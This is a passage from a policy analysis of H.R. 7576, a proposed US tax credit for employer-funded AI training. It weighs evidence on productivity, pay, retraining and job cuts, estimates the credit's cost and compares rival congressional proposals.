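The experiment had other problems. One group attended in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and the AI grader gave an average score of about 17, while human graders gave about 12. The experiment also compared two kinds of training with each other, so it couldn't show whether either was better than no training.

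Its other result is more useful to anyone designing a course. Earlier in the day, employees had worked in pairs on a plan for adopting AI. The afternoon group had to follow a set procedure: discuss the plan on a video call, then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The morning group could work however they liked. The pairs following the procedure averaged 10.7 out of 22, and the others averaged 15.6. Each group had 97 pairs, and 26 of those following the procedure produced no document, compared with four of the others.

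Some of that was bad luck, because many pairs couldn't connect to each other. The grader also favored longer documents, which accounts for perhaps a third of the gap. But a company could easily have taught this procedure in an in-house workshop and claimed the tax credit for it.

Startups have produced far larger gains. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Every startup got access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

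The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. One company with no technical staff built a system that sorted contracts, checked them against the rules and priced bids. Its revenue went from zero to $40,000 during the ten-week program.

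The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so the average doesn't describe a typical startup. Suppose nine startups earn $1,000 each with or without seeing the cases, and a tenth goes from $21,000 to $48,000 after seeing them. Total revenue rises 1.9 times, from $30,000 to $57,000, even though nine of the ten gained nothing. The real results were presumably less extreme.

Both groups had the same technical training, so the experiment measured the value of knowing where to use AI among people who already knew how to use it. It doesn't show what a course on prompts or machine learning is worth. Kim, Kim and Koning call finding where to use AI the mapping problem. A founder can solve it by redesigning the company, but a receptionist who learns about it in a half-day course probably can't redesign the clinic she works for. If the result also holds in larger companies, the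 most valuable AI training may be for managers, which isn't what the bill's sponsors emphasize.

Among ordinary employees in the Danish survey, 19% of those whose workplaces combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. But where employers offered training without encouraging use, chatbot users reported smaller benefits than where employers encouraged it. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that many of these courses aimed to prevent misuse rather than to speed up work. A session on keeping customer records out of a chatbot won't make employees faster, though it may still be worthwhile, and the bill lists AI ethics as a qualifying subject.

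All of these time savings are workers' own estimates. So are the savings from the British pilot, which Google reports as more than 122 hours a year, or roughly two and a half hours a week. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, reviewed research from seven countries and found that productivity gains were real but uneven and often unverified (*The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, 2026).

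A trial at the Spanish bank BBVA could improve on this. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (Roldan Mones, 2026) describes a plan to compare more than 700 relationship managers, who look after the bank's clients, at about 300 branches in Spain and Mexico. Everyone keeps their existing AI tools. Managers at half the branches attend a three-hour session built around their daily tasks, and the rest get the same session about six months later. The bank randomizes branches rather than individuals because trained managers would otherwise pass on what they had learned to untrained colleagues at the same branch.

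The trial will measure how long paperwork takes, how often managers close deals, what clients think of them, and how they do on the scorecards that determine their bonuses. It is about as close as anyone has come to testing the sort of course that H.R. 7576 would subsidize, and is due to finish in mid-2027. With 700 people, it can reliably detect only fairly large effects, of around a quarter of the normal spread in performance between managers. It could therefore miss a smaller benefit that would still justify the cost of three hours of training.

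### Pay

The best evidence on pay again comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to monthly government records of pay and hours, so they could check workers' answers against what employers paid.

Better-paid people were more likely to take up chatbots. Users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than similar workers who didn't use them, and other users earned about 4% more, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Anyone who compares the pay of trained and untrained American workers could easily mistake a similar gap for an effect of training. A future report on the credit that made this mistake would probably show very encouraging results.

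Between November 2022 and December 2024, the pay and hours of chatbot users and non-users changed by about the same amount. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Pay didn't rise detectably even for people who used chatbots every day, said they saved more than an hour a day, or had employers that provided encouragement, a company chatbot and training.

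Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other work tasks. Their employers may have kept the benefit, as the theory of wage compression predicts. Workers may also have overestimated how much time they saved, or been content with easier work at the same pay. Rigid pay scales are a less likely explanation, because the results were similar for teachers, whose unions negotiate their pay, and for software developers, who mostly negotiate their own.

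The Danish results rule out a large average raise for people who started using chatbots in those two years, but training could still be worth something to workers. For someone earning $60,000 a year, 2% is $1,200. The $2,000 course in the earlier example raised an employee's pay by $400 a year, or 0.7% of that salary, which is too small a gain for the Danish data to detect. A half-day session costing $220 would be worthwhile with a much smaller raise.

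AI tools have improved a lot since December 2024, so later data could show different results. The study also measures the effect of using chatbots in general, and the training was not randomly assigned.

### Moving to another job

Some workers will need a different job rather than a better way to do their current one. The largest study of this is *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues. It used records from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law that funds job training, to study 1.9 million courses of occupational training taken by jobseekers between 2012 and 2024. It compared each trainee with a similar person who sought help from the same system but received only job search assistance.

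The researchers sorted trainees by how much of their old job AI could do. One researcher told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most exposed were often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, while movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers were among the least exposed.

Training raised earnings throughout the period for people from less exposed occupations. For those from highly exposed ones, it added about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 by 2022–2024, or about $12,000 a year, a large gain for a former cashier. The shortage of workers after the pandemic may explain part of the increase, although the comparison group was looking for jobs in the same market. People who sign up for a course may also be more determined than those who don't, and matching on age or past earnings can't fully correct for that.

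Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to workers moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and to a lesser extent to courses that taught skills useful alongside it. They also find that workers from many occupations can gain by training for more AI-intensive jobs, but on average an office clerk seems to have been better off training for work that AI can't do.

H.R. 7576 would credit only AI training, so a clerk's employer could claim the credit for a course on chatbots but not for one that prepared her to work as an electrician. Her employer would have little reason to pay for the electrician's course anyway, since she would leave as soon as she finished it.

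There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to people who already have a job. Part of a jobseeker's gain can come from finding work at all, or finding it sooner, and an employee already has work. Jobseekers also choose a course for their own benefit, within what the program will fund, while an employer chooses one to benefit the company. And training for a new occupation usually takes weeks or months, so an afternoon learning to write prompts probably wouldn't have a similar effect.

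The results do suggest that people in jobs exposed to AI, many of them in clerical work or customer service, can learn a new occupation and earn more from it. Employers and officials sometimes doubt this.

Many workers exposed to AI might be able to find new jobs even without training. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates 300 occupations on characteristics that would help workers find a new job if they lost their current one. Of the 34.7 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations with above-average scores. The other 10.8 million or so would probably find it harder. The ratings are a prediction, since most of these people haven't lost their jobs, but they suggest that help with retraining should go to a minority of exposed workers, which a credit available for every employee doesn't do.

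Chatbots themselves may help some people change occupation. In Denmark, users became more likely than non-users to switch after ChatGPT came out, especially into IT support and office work. There was no such pattern for teaching or accounting, which require years of formal education. Those who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but that isn't all due to AI, because people often change jobs to get a raise.

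Job changes are the only outcome in the Danish pay records on which chatbot users differ from other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the link between chatbot use and changing jobs was about equally strong whatever the employer had done about AI, and strongest among people who used chatbots daily. Employers' AI policies therefore seem to have had little effect on whether staff left.

### Do the skills last?

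One objection to subsidizing AI training is that the skills will soon be out of date. Early chatbot users learned tricks for wording requests, but plain requests often work with newer models. A course that teaches where to find a feature may be wrong after the next update.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly these skills become outdated, so the argument rests mostly on what the courses teach. Knowledge of menus and prompt formulas probably becomes outdated fastest. Explaining a task clearly, with the necessary background, is useful with any model and with human colleagues. The ability to check output should stay useful too. Checking may get harder as models improve, because people stop looking for mistakes once mistakes are rare.

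The new AI-related tasks that Danish employees reported fit this fairly well. About 35% involved reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved integrating AI into the way their workplace operates. For instance, legal staff wrote policies on AI use, and teachers worked out which homework a chatbot had written. The remaining tasks mostly involved producing content with AI, where skill in prompting matters more.

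People also forget what they learn. Farach and colleagues cite earlier research showing that brief training often changes people's attitudes immediately, but the change fades unless reinforced. Using AI every day after a course provides that reinforcement. The British pilot is mildly reassuring on this point, and researchers in the bank trial with 10,000 employees will measure use five to eight weeks in.

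A cheap course can be worth teaching even if the skill doesn't last long. If everything people learned in the $220 session on prompts became useless after six months, or about 125 working days, the 15 minutes saved each day would still have been worth $1,250 per person.

The objection applies more strongly to long courses. The engineer's $9,000 machine learning course would have to save her half an hour every working day to pay for itself within a year. She may save that much if the course teaches principles that hold for a decade, but not if it mostly teaches one vendor's software. So the objection supports choosing the content of long courses carefully much more than it supports avoiding short ones.

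If staff need a new half-day course every year, their employer can claim the credit every year. The public would be subsidizing training that keeps skills at the same level rather than building on them.

### Training and job cuts

The more serious objection is that training could help a company do the same work with fewer people. Suppose ten clerks each process 100 invoices a day, and a course raises that to 125. Unless the company has 25% more invoices to process, it now needs only eight clerks, and the tax credit would have helped pay for the course that made the other two redundant.

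Few companies report that AI has led them to cut jobs so far. In Census Bureau data from November 2025 to January 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 66% of firms (presumably of those that use AI) used it to help workers with their tasks, and only 2% reported reducing employment. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that about 90% of firms surveyed in four countries said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the past three years.

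In the Census data, however, firms that used AI in more parts of the business, or invested more in changing how they operate, were more likely to report a fall in employment. Once the researchers accounted for this, they found no such link for firms whose workers used AI in their individual tasks. Jobs therefore seem to be at more risk when a company reorganizes around AI than when employees use it for tasks such as writing emails.

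A basic course on prompts mostly helps with individual tasks. But the U.S. Census Bureau lists training among the operational changes it asks firms about, along with new workflows and technology, so some of the firms that invested and cut jobs may also have been training their staff. The job cuts may also have come first, if companies that were already shrinking turned to AI to cut costs. In the same research, firms that used AI more widely tended to perform better commercially, which makes this less likely as a general explanation but doesn't rule it out.

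Denmark provides a stronger test because its records follow workplaces over time. Employment of young workers fell there in occupations exposed to AI, as it has in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the fall was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which suggests that AI adoption didn't cause it. These workplaces hired and lost staff at about the same rate as others, even when they also provided a company chatbot and training.

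The startup experiment had a mixed result for workers. The companies that studied how others had reorganized wanted about as many staff as the rest, so nobody seems to have lost a job as a result. But companies normally hire as they grow, and these apparently didn't need to, even though they earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. One field services startup replaced its chain of dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection with a series of AI modules.

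If startups built around AI become more common, the people most affected may be those who never get hired, and a credit for training employees can't help them. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared such startups in the US with others of the same age in the same industry. The AI startups were 25% smaller, although investors valued them about as highly. Their shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% lower, while their share of engineers was 13% higher. Much of the difference comes from building AI into the product rather than giving AI tools to staff, so training existing employees wouldn't necessarily turn an ordinary company into this kind of firm.

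*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that employees, on average, expected AI to raise employment at their own firms by 0.5% over the next three years. Their employers, who make the hiring decisions, were less optimistic.

Training could still protect the person who gets it. If the company with ten clerks decides to keep eight, it will probably keep the ones best at using AI. A clerk who took the course would then be safer, but only because a colleague who didn't would be more likely to lose their job. If all ten take it, none gains an advantage and two still lose their jobs. A worker can therefore be right to want AI training even if a subsidy for everyone's training saves no jobs.

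## What might the credit cost, and how much new training would it buy?

Employers might claim between about $500 million and $11 billion in credits a year. The range is wide because nobody has good figures on how much American employers spend on AI training, and the bill doesn't make clear how much of that spending would qualify. If employers respond about as strongly as they did to earlier subsidies, the government would probably give up more than $2 in tax revenue for every extra dollar they spend on training.

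No official estimate of the cost appears to exist. By law, the official revenue estimates for tax bills come from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) uses those figures, according to CBO (2024). Neither body seems to have published anything on this bill, and the American Action Forum doesn't estimate the cost either. The bill sets no limit on the total cost and names no source of revenue, so Congress would have to borrow the money or find it elsewhere in the budget.

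### How much do employers spend on AI training?

American employers with at least 100 staff spent $102.8 billion on training of all kinds in 2025, according to *Training* magazine's *2025 Training Industry Report*. Of that, $64.7 billion paid the salaries of training staff, $16 billion went to outside products and services, and $22.1 billion covered other costs such as travel and equipment. The total is rough, because the magazine surveyed its own contacts online and multiplied their average budget by the number of companies in a business database. It rose by about 5% from the year before, mainly because the database listed more companies. The average budget fell at both large and small companies.

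Training Industry, a research company, estimates that companies in North America spent $186.4 billion on training in 2025 and will spend $189.2 billion in 2026. These figures include Canada, but its economy is less than a tenth the size of the American one, so most of the gap between estimates must come from which employers and costs each includes.

None of these sources reports how much of the money goes on AI. In the Training magazine survey, the largest categories were compliance training and management training, at 13% of budgets each, followed by IT training and onboarding at 11% each. AI training was therefore probably no more than 11%. A quarter of the organizations expected to put more money into it the following year. (The same survey found that AI accounted for 2% of training hours, but that refers to AI as a way of delivering lessons, not as their subject.)

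The true share may be much lower than 11%. Only 32% of organizations offered AI training in 2026 beyond what compliance required, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. If those organizations spent a tenth of their training budgets on AI and the others spent nothing, the overall share would be about 3%.

Training magazine's total also leaves out the wages of employees while they attend training, which the bill would count for accredited courses and perhaps for in-house ones. Surveys of training hours give some idea of how large those wages are. One, by the Association for Talent Development (ATD 2026), covers 340 organizations. The last column below values each hour at $40, as in earlier examples.

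| Source | Spending per person | Hours per person | Value of paid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training magazine, 2025 | $874 | 40 | $1,600 |
| ATD, 2025 | $846 | 16.7 | $668 |
| SHRM, 2026 (medians) | $299 | 8 | $320 |

Counting wages would raise the cost of training by about 80% according to ATD's figures, roughly double it according to SHRM's and nearly triple it according to Training magazine's. The cost of the credit could therefore change by billions of dollars depending on how the Treasury interprets one badly drafted clause.

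These averages also suggest that the $2,500 cap would do little to limit the credit's cost. An employer reaches the cap by spending $8,333 per person, but even the highest figures in the table are below $2,500 per person, including wages and training in every subject.

### A low and a high estimate

Let *B* be the training that employers claim the credit for but would have bought anyway, *A* the additional training they buy because of the credit, and *s* the credit rate. The credits then total *s*(*B* + *A*).

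| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on all training | $102.8 billion | $189.2 billion |
| Share spent on AI | 3% | 11% |
| Wages of employees being trained | Add nothing | Double the cost |
| Share of AI training that employers claim for | 50% | 80% |
| Training they would have bought anyway (*B*) | $1.5 billion | $33.3 billion |
| Increase because of the credit | 4% | 12% |
| Additional training (*A*) | $0.06 billion | $4.0 billion |
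| Credits claimed | $0.5 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Net cost after the smaller deduction | $0.4 billion | $8.8 billion |

The 4% and 12% increases come from the English pilots, as scaled in the section on earlier subsidies. The shares that employers claim for are guesses. The low estimate excludes wages, on the assumption that few employees would take accredited courses and that the Treasury wouldn't count wages for in-house courses. The last row assumes that every claimant pays the 21% corporate rate and can use its whole credit.

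Most of the gap between the estimates comes from different assumptions about how much AI training already takes place and how to treat wages. Employers' response to the credit hardly affects the total. Even if the high estimate assumed no response, employers would still claim $10 billion.

Existing credits for employers vary even more in cost. The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* estimates that the research credit will cost $36.5 billion in fiscal year 2026, about three times the high estimate for the training credit. The work opportunity credit, which rewarded employers for hiring people from certain disadvantaged groups, cost $2.1 billion in 2025, more than four times the low estimate. But the credit for employers that provide child care will cost only $40 million in 2026, and the one for paid family leave $110 million. The training credit could also cost less than $500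 million if most employers did not claim it.

The research credit is probably the better guide, since many companies already do research and can claim the credit for it. Most employers would have to start offering a new benefit to get the child care credit. The research credit is less generous in one respect, because it covers only spending above a base amount, yet the U.S. Treasury expects it to cost $477 billion over ten years.

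Congress usually also looks at a tax bill's cost over ten years. If AI training didn't grow, the two estimates would come to about $5 billion and $112 billion over that period. But AI training will almost certainly grow, and the credit has no end date.

### The cost of each additional dollar

The government's cost for each additional dollar of training is the total credit divided by the additional training, or *s*(*B* + *A*) / *A*. The table below keeps *B* at $10 billion, between the two estimates, and varies only the response.

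| Additional training (*A*) | Credits claimed | Credit per additional dollar | After the smaller deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | $3.1 billion | $7.80 | $6.16 |
| $1 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.30 | $2.61 |
| $1.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.80 | $2.21 |
| $5 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.90 | $0.71 |

The last column allows for the smaller deduction, which at a 21% tax rate gives the government back 21 cents of every dollar of credit. (This ignores the ordinary deduction on the additional courses themselves, which could cost the government up to another 21 cents per dollar. The companies that sell the courses would pay some of that back in tax.)

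A quicker way to calculate the cost per extra dollar of training is to divide the credit rate by the share of credited training that is additional. If 10% is additional, each extra dollar costs the government 30% divided by 10%, or $3. To keep that cost to $1 or less, at least 30% would have to be additional. Employers would reach 30% by spending everything they save on more AI training, which seems optimistic given the evidence from earlier subsidies. The $5 billion row is based on an even stronger response.

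Between the first row and the last, the total cost rises by less than half, while new training rises more than twelvefold. An official revenue estimate would therefore give Congress a reasonable idea of what the credit cost, but very little information about whether it worked. U.S. Treasury estimates for existing credits have the same limitation because they measure lost revenue, not what companies would have done without the credit.

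The first year would be worse than any row in the table if the bill passed with its current, retroactive start date.

### What would push the cost up or down?

Relabeling existing courses as AI training would raise the cost without adding any training. IT training took up 11% of budgets in the Training magazine survey, or about $11.3 billion. If companies described half of that as AI training, they could claim another $1.7 billion in credits for unchanged courses. In the formula, relabeled spending adds to the credits claimed but not to *A*. With $10 billion of existing AI training, $1 billion of additional training and $5 billion of relabeled spending, each additional dollar of training would cost $4.80, or $3.79 after accounting for the smaller deduction.

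Salaries of training staff may be the easiest cost to relabel as AI training. They make up 63% of the spending that Training magazine counts, and the bill covers any expense related to providing AI training in-house. If a company pays a trainer $80,000 a year and she spends one day a week teaching people to use AI, the company could claim $4,800 for her time, provided she teaches enough people to keep the claim within the cap. If it reported two days a week instead, it could claim $9,600, and an auditor would struggle to prove that she spent the second day on something else.

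Low awareness would reduce the cost, but it might not make the credit better value. Some companies might discover the credit only after their courses had finished, and their claims would add to the cost without adding any training. The government may also find it hard to tell how many employers claim a credit. About 2 million workers were certified for the work opportunity credit in fiscal year 2017, but *The Work Opportunity Tax Credit* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) notes that there were no definitive data on employers' claims.

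The credit would also cost less because some employers owe no income tax. Training magazine's total includes educational institutions, many of which are public or nonprofit and couldn't use the credit. Companies making a loss would mostly use their credits later, so part of the cost would move into future years.

The work opportunity credit shows how long that can take. It expired at the end of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025*, but the U.S. Treasury expects it to cost another $3.1 billion from 2026 to 2035, including $40 million in the final year. Most of the later cost is presumably from companies using credits they had already earned. If Congress passed the training credit and later repealed it, the government could likewise keep paying for years for courses taken before the repeal.

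### What would the additional training have to be worth?

Paying $2.61 for a dollar of additional training isn't necessarily a bad deal, because most of the $2.61 is deadweight, which is a loss to the government but not to the country as a whole. Someone who thinks the government has much better uses for the money would still want the new training to produce very large benefits, while someone who cares only about the total effect on the economy could accept smaller ones.

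Even on the second view, the transfer has a cost, because taxes discourage some work and investment. Suppose raising a dollar of tax costs the economy 25 cents this way (economists' estimates vary a lot). Raising $2.61 would then cost about 65 cents. The additional training itself costs a dollar, so it would have to produce at least $1.65 in benefits to be worthwhile. If employers responded strongly enough to bring the government's cost down to $0.71, benefits of $1.18 would be enough.

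The $2,000 course in the earlier example produced $3,000 of benefits, or $1.50 for each dollar spent. It would pass the second test and fail the first. So the same course could be a good or bad use of public money, depending on how many other courses the government had to subsidize to get it.

The most valuable courses probably add little to the case for the credit, because well-informed employers would buy them without it. The credit would mostly add the courses described earlier, which return the employer between 70 cents and $1 per dollar spent. For the total return to reach $1.65, workers and their future employers would have to gain another 65 to 95 cents.

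For a $2,000 course, that means $1,300 to $1,900 in total, or $650 to $950 a year over two years. Some of that would go to the worker's next employer instead of into her pay. A raise of that size would have been too small to detect in the Danish pay data.

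## How do the other proposals in Congress differ?

The proposal most similar to the AI Workforce Training Act (H.R. 7576) would give a credit only for training a company buys beyond its usual amount. That would cost the government far less, but it would give many companies almost no reason to train more. Other proposals would fund colleges or support people who have lost their jobs, whom H.R. 7576 does not cover. None of these bills is law, and all of them, including H.R. 7576, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

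### A credit for increases in training

Senator Mark Warner and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Investing in American Workers Act (S. 3489 in the Senate, H.R. 6752 in the House) on 16 December 2025, two days before the date on Gottheimer's draft. The act and H.R. 7576 would each create a section 45BB of the tax code and become item 42 on the list of general business credits, so one would need to be renumbered if both passed.

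Warner and Krishnamoorthi's *Investing in American Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give employers a tax credit equal to 20% of the amount by which this year's spending on qualifying training exceeds their average for the previous three years, adjusted for inflation. The credit covers training in any subject, so employers would have no tax reason to replace a welding course with one on chatbots.

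Suppose a company has been spending $100,000 a year on training that would qualify under both bills, and raises this to $150,000. H.R. 7576 would credit 30% of the whole $150,000, or $45,000, provided the company trained enough people to stay within the cap. The rival bill would credit 20% of the $50,000 increase, or $10,000. Both bills would reduce the company's deduction by the amount of the credit, so at the 21% corporate rate it would gain $35,550 under H.R. 7576 and $7,900 under the rival bill.

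If the credit caused the whole increase, each extra dollar of training would cost the government 90 cents under H.R. 7576 and 20 cents under the rival proposal. But an incremental credit rewards growth in training whatever caused it. If the company would have raised its spending to $140,000 anyway, only $10,000 of the training is additional, and each extra dollar costs $4.50 under H.R. 7576 and $1 under the rival proposal. This matters a lot for AI training, which is probably growing quickly without a tax credit. A company that hires more people could also earn the incremental credit without training anyone more than before, because the baseline isn't adjusted for the number of staff.

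The rival bill would make it easier to find out whether its credit worked, because a company claiming it would have to calculate what it spent on training in the previous three years. H.R. 7576 doesn't require anyone to collect that information.

The inflation adjustment seems to contain a drafting error, which Congress could fix in a few words. It multiplies past spending by the tax code's cost-of-living adjustment, which is the percentage by which prices have risen. If prices had risen 3%, the bill, read literally, would count $100,000 of past spending as $3,000 instead of $103,000, and the company would get a credit on nearly everything it spent.

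### Why the 20% rate is misleading

The more serious weakness is that extra spending this year raises the baseline for the next three years. The table below follows the same company if it keeps spending $150,000 a year, ignoring inflation.

| Year | Spending | Three-year baseline | Credit under the rival bill | Credit under H.R. 7576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $45,000 |
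| 2 | $150,000 | $116,667 | $6,667 | $45,000 |
| 3 | $150,000 | $133,333 | $3,333 | $45,000 |
| 4 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $45,000 |
| Total | $600,000 | | $20,000 | $180,000 |

From the fourth year on, the company trains 50% more than it used to and gets nothing for it.

The effect on a single extra dollar is easier to see with a formula. If *s* is the credit rate and *r* is the discount rate, a company that is always above its baseline gains

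*s* × [1 − ⅓ × (1/(1+*r*) + 1/(1+*r*)² + 1/(1+*r*)³)]

The extra dollar earns 20 cents of credit now. It also raises the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which costs the company 6.7 cents of credit a year. Those losses add up to 20 cents, so the company gains only by getting the money earlier. At a real discount rate of 5%, the losses are worth about 18.2 cents today, which leaves a gain of about 1.8 cents.

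A gain of 1.8 cents per dollar is too little to change many decisions. The employer in the earlier example expected to get $1,760 back from a $2,000 course. The gain would lower the course's effective cost to about $1,963, so the employer would still decline to buy it. H.R. 7576 would lower the effective cost to $1,400, which is less than the employer expected to get back.

A company that trains heavily for one year and then drops below its baseline would gain more, keeping the full 20 cents because it has no later credits to lose. A company well below its baseline gets nothing for a small increase. The incentive is strongest for companies with erratic training budgets, which is an odd group to favor. Managers may not think three years ahead, in which case the 20% rate would influence them more than this calculation implies.

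The incremental credit can even be worse value than a volume credit. Suppose a company's training budget grows 25% a year whatever Congress does. Its baseline is then always about 65% of its current spending, so its credit equals 7% of its training budget, but it still gains only 1.8 cents for each extra dollar it spends. A 7% credit on all its training would cost the government the same and give the company 7 cents for each extra dollar. Many companies that are just starting to train staff in AI are probably more like this one than the company in the table.

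The research credit, which Warner calls "a proven model" for his bill in the announcement by the Office of Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, had the same problem in its early years. Congress created it in 1981 with a baseline that moved with the previous three years' spending, and replaced that baseline in 1989, largely because it weakened the incentive so much. Companies can now choose a version whose baseline is half their average spending over the previous three years.

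Halving the baseline in Warner's bill would raise the gain on an extra dollar from 1.8 cents to about 10.9 cents. It would also pay the company in the table $15,000 every year, indefinitely, for training that had become routine. Congress could instead fix the baseline at what a company spent before the credit began, which would preserve the full 20 cents. That would work for a few years, until most companies had outgrown the baseline or were too new to have a record from that period.

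Companies that had no qualifying training in at least one of the previous three years would instead get 10% of everything they spend on it. This makes sense for a company that has never trained anyone, but it also rewards skipping a year. A company that spends $150,000 every year would get nothing once its baseline has caught up with its spending. If it spent $200,000 a year for three years and nothing in the fourth, it would spend the same in total and collect $60,000 every four years. The rule would reward American employers for moving training around to fit a tax rule, as Dutch employers did.

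### Credentials, pay and small employers

Warner's bill is much stricter about what counts as training. The training must lead to a credential on a state's list under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, such as a license, an industry certificate or a two-year degree. It must also come from an approved kind of provider. Employers can run a program themselves, but it must still lead to a listed credential.

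A half-day session on writing prompts would not qualify for the credit under these rules. Purdue's 15-hour course might qualify, but only in states that list its credential, so a company with offices in two states could get the credit for one employee but not for another who took the same course. Warner's bill also seems to require the employee to pass, so an employer might lose the credit if an employee failed the final exam. Under H.R. 7576, an employer could claim the credit even for someone who enrolled and never attended.

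The strict rules direct the money towards longer courses that give workers skills, and proof of those skills, that they can take to another employer. This is the training with the best case for a subsidy. The rules would also make it harder to pass off a staff meeting as training, but they would exclude most of the AI training that companies now buy. Because a credential makes it easier for an employee to leave, employers need a bigger incentive to pay for these courses than for others. For a company that steadily expands its training, 1.8 cents on the dollar is too small an incentive.

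The bill sets the pay ceiling at about $96,000, which is 60% of the $160,000 threshold the tax code uses to identify highly paid employees for pension rules. The engineer in the earlier example, at $75 an hour, would be over the ceiling if she worked full time, so her employer would get nothing for her $9,000 course. A receptionist at $20 an hour would be well under it. H.R. 7576 would give the engineer's employer $2,500 and the receptionist's employer $1,380.

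This ceiling avoids paying companies to train their best-paid staff, who already get a disproportionate share of training. But the credit doesn't phase out gradually, so an employer could pay for a course in March for someone earning $94,000, give her a $3,000 bonus in December, and lose the whole credit for her.

Travel, hotels and meals don't count either. The U.S. Senate text doesn't mention wages paid during training, so it's unclear whether "any expenditures" on training include them. The same doubt applies to in-house sessions under H.R. 7576.

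Warner's bill would do more than H.R. 7576 for employers that owe little income tax. A business with less than $5 million in annual receipts, or a tax-exempt organization of any size, could use up to $250,000 of the credit against payroll tax. Charities would get almost nothing from H.R. 7576. For example, a start-up with a $1 million payroll and no profit owes about $62,000 a year as its share of Social Security tax, or $15,500 a quarter. Under Warner's bill, it could use a $10,000 training credit in the first full quarter after filing its tax return, whereas under H.R. 7576 it would have to wait until it owed income tax.

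A strict reading of the text could deny the payroll option to the firms that most need it. The option applies to a credit "determined under subsection (a)", which contains the 20% calculation. A start-up that has never paid for a credential would instead fall under the 10% rule for companies with no recent training, which is in subsection (d).

The bill's timing is better than H.R. 7576's. The credit would start with tax years that begin after the bill becomes law, so nobody could claim it for courses they had already bought. The bill would also give the Labor Department a year to explain which credentials count, while H.R. 7576 would set no deadline for the Treasury's regulations.

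Warner introduced the Senate version without cosponsors, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day. The bill has been introduced before; the software company Workday, which endorsed it in Krishnamoorthi's announcement, welcomed its "reintroduction". The National Skills Coalition, Jobs for the Future and the American Association of Community Colleges also support it.

### Credits for colleges and for cybersecurity

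Congressman Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from San Jose, proposes a tax credit for companies that help train people they don't yet employ. Under his SKILL Act, companies would support registered apprenticeships or short courses at public colleges, for example by helping to write the curriculum or donating equipment. According to Liccardo's one-page summary, *The SKILL Act*, a company would get $2,500 for each student who completed the program and another $2,500 for each graduate it hired.

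The government would limit the credits to $500 million a year, divided among the states by population. A state agency would decide which groups of colleges received the credits and which companies could claim them. The $500 million would pay for 200,000 students a year if companies hired none of them, and 100,000 if companies hired them all.

Liccardo announced the bill in June 2026 with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, which already works with California's community colleges on AI courses. ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026) gives the example of Gabriel Huerta, who left the audio industry, took a free mechatronics course at West Valley College in Saratoga, and became a technician at the local water utility. H.R. 7576 would do little for someone like him, because few employers will pay for a course that leads to a job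 with another employer.

Paying for completions and hires gives companies a reason to care whether a course is good. It could also encourage colleges to make courses easier to pass. The amount per student is the same however much a company contributes, and Liccardo's summary mentions no minimum contribution. A company that gave $10,000 of equipment to a program with 100 graduates could perhaps claim $250,000, unless the state refused. Many of the graduates would have found jobs anyway, quite possibly with the same company.

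Liccardo's summary cites the federal government's "poor track record" of helping displaced workers into new jobs as a reason to rely on employers. That judgment is too harsh, at least for recent years, because the study of 1.9 million federally funded courses described earlier found large gains in earnings, including for people from jobs exposed to AI.

A 2025 bill drafted by Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, would subsidize the places where training happens. The *Skilled Workforce Act* offers a 30% credit for buildings and equipment at public high schools, trade schools and community colleges. It limits the credits to $500 million in total, not per year, which would support about $1.7 billion of investment. At least $100 million of the credits would go to projects involving schools in poor or rural areas, or schools that the Bureau of Indian Education funds.

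The Treasury would choose the projects, and each would then have three years to open. Companies could sell the credit or, in some cases, take it as a cash payment, so even those with small tax bills could use it. The Treasury could also check what it was paying for, since a welding workshop is much harder to fake than a day of AI training. But the credit doesn't cover teachers' salaries, and a college that can't afford an instructor would get little use from a new laboratory. The industries Ossoff lists include semiconductors, energy, construction and aviation, but not AI, although the Treasury could add other fields.

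Ted Lieu's package, the American Leadership in AI Act, limits its 50% training credit to cybersecurity. There is a separate case for subsidizing this training, because an employee who clicks on a malicious link may also harm her employer's customers and suppliers, and the employer has no reason to count their losses when deciding how much training to buy. That case holds even if no other company ever poaches her.

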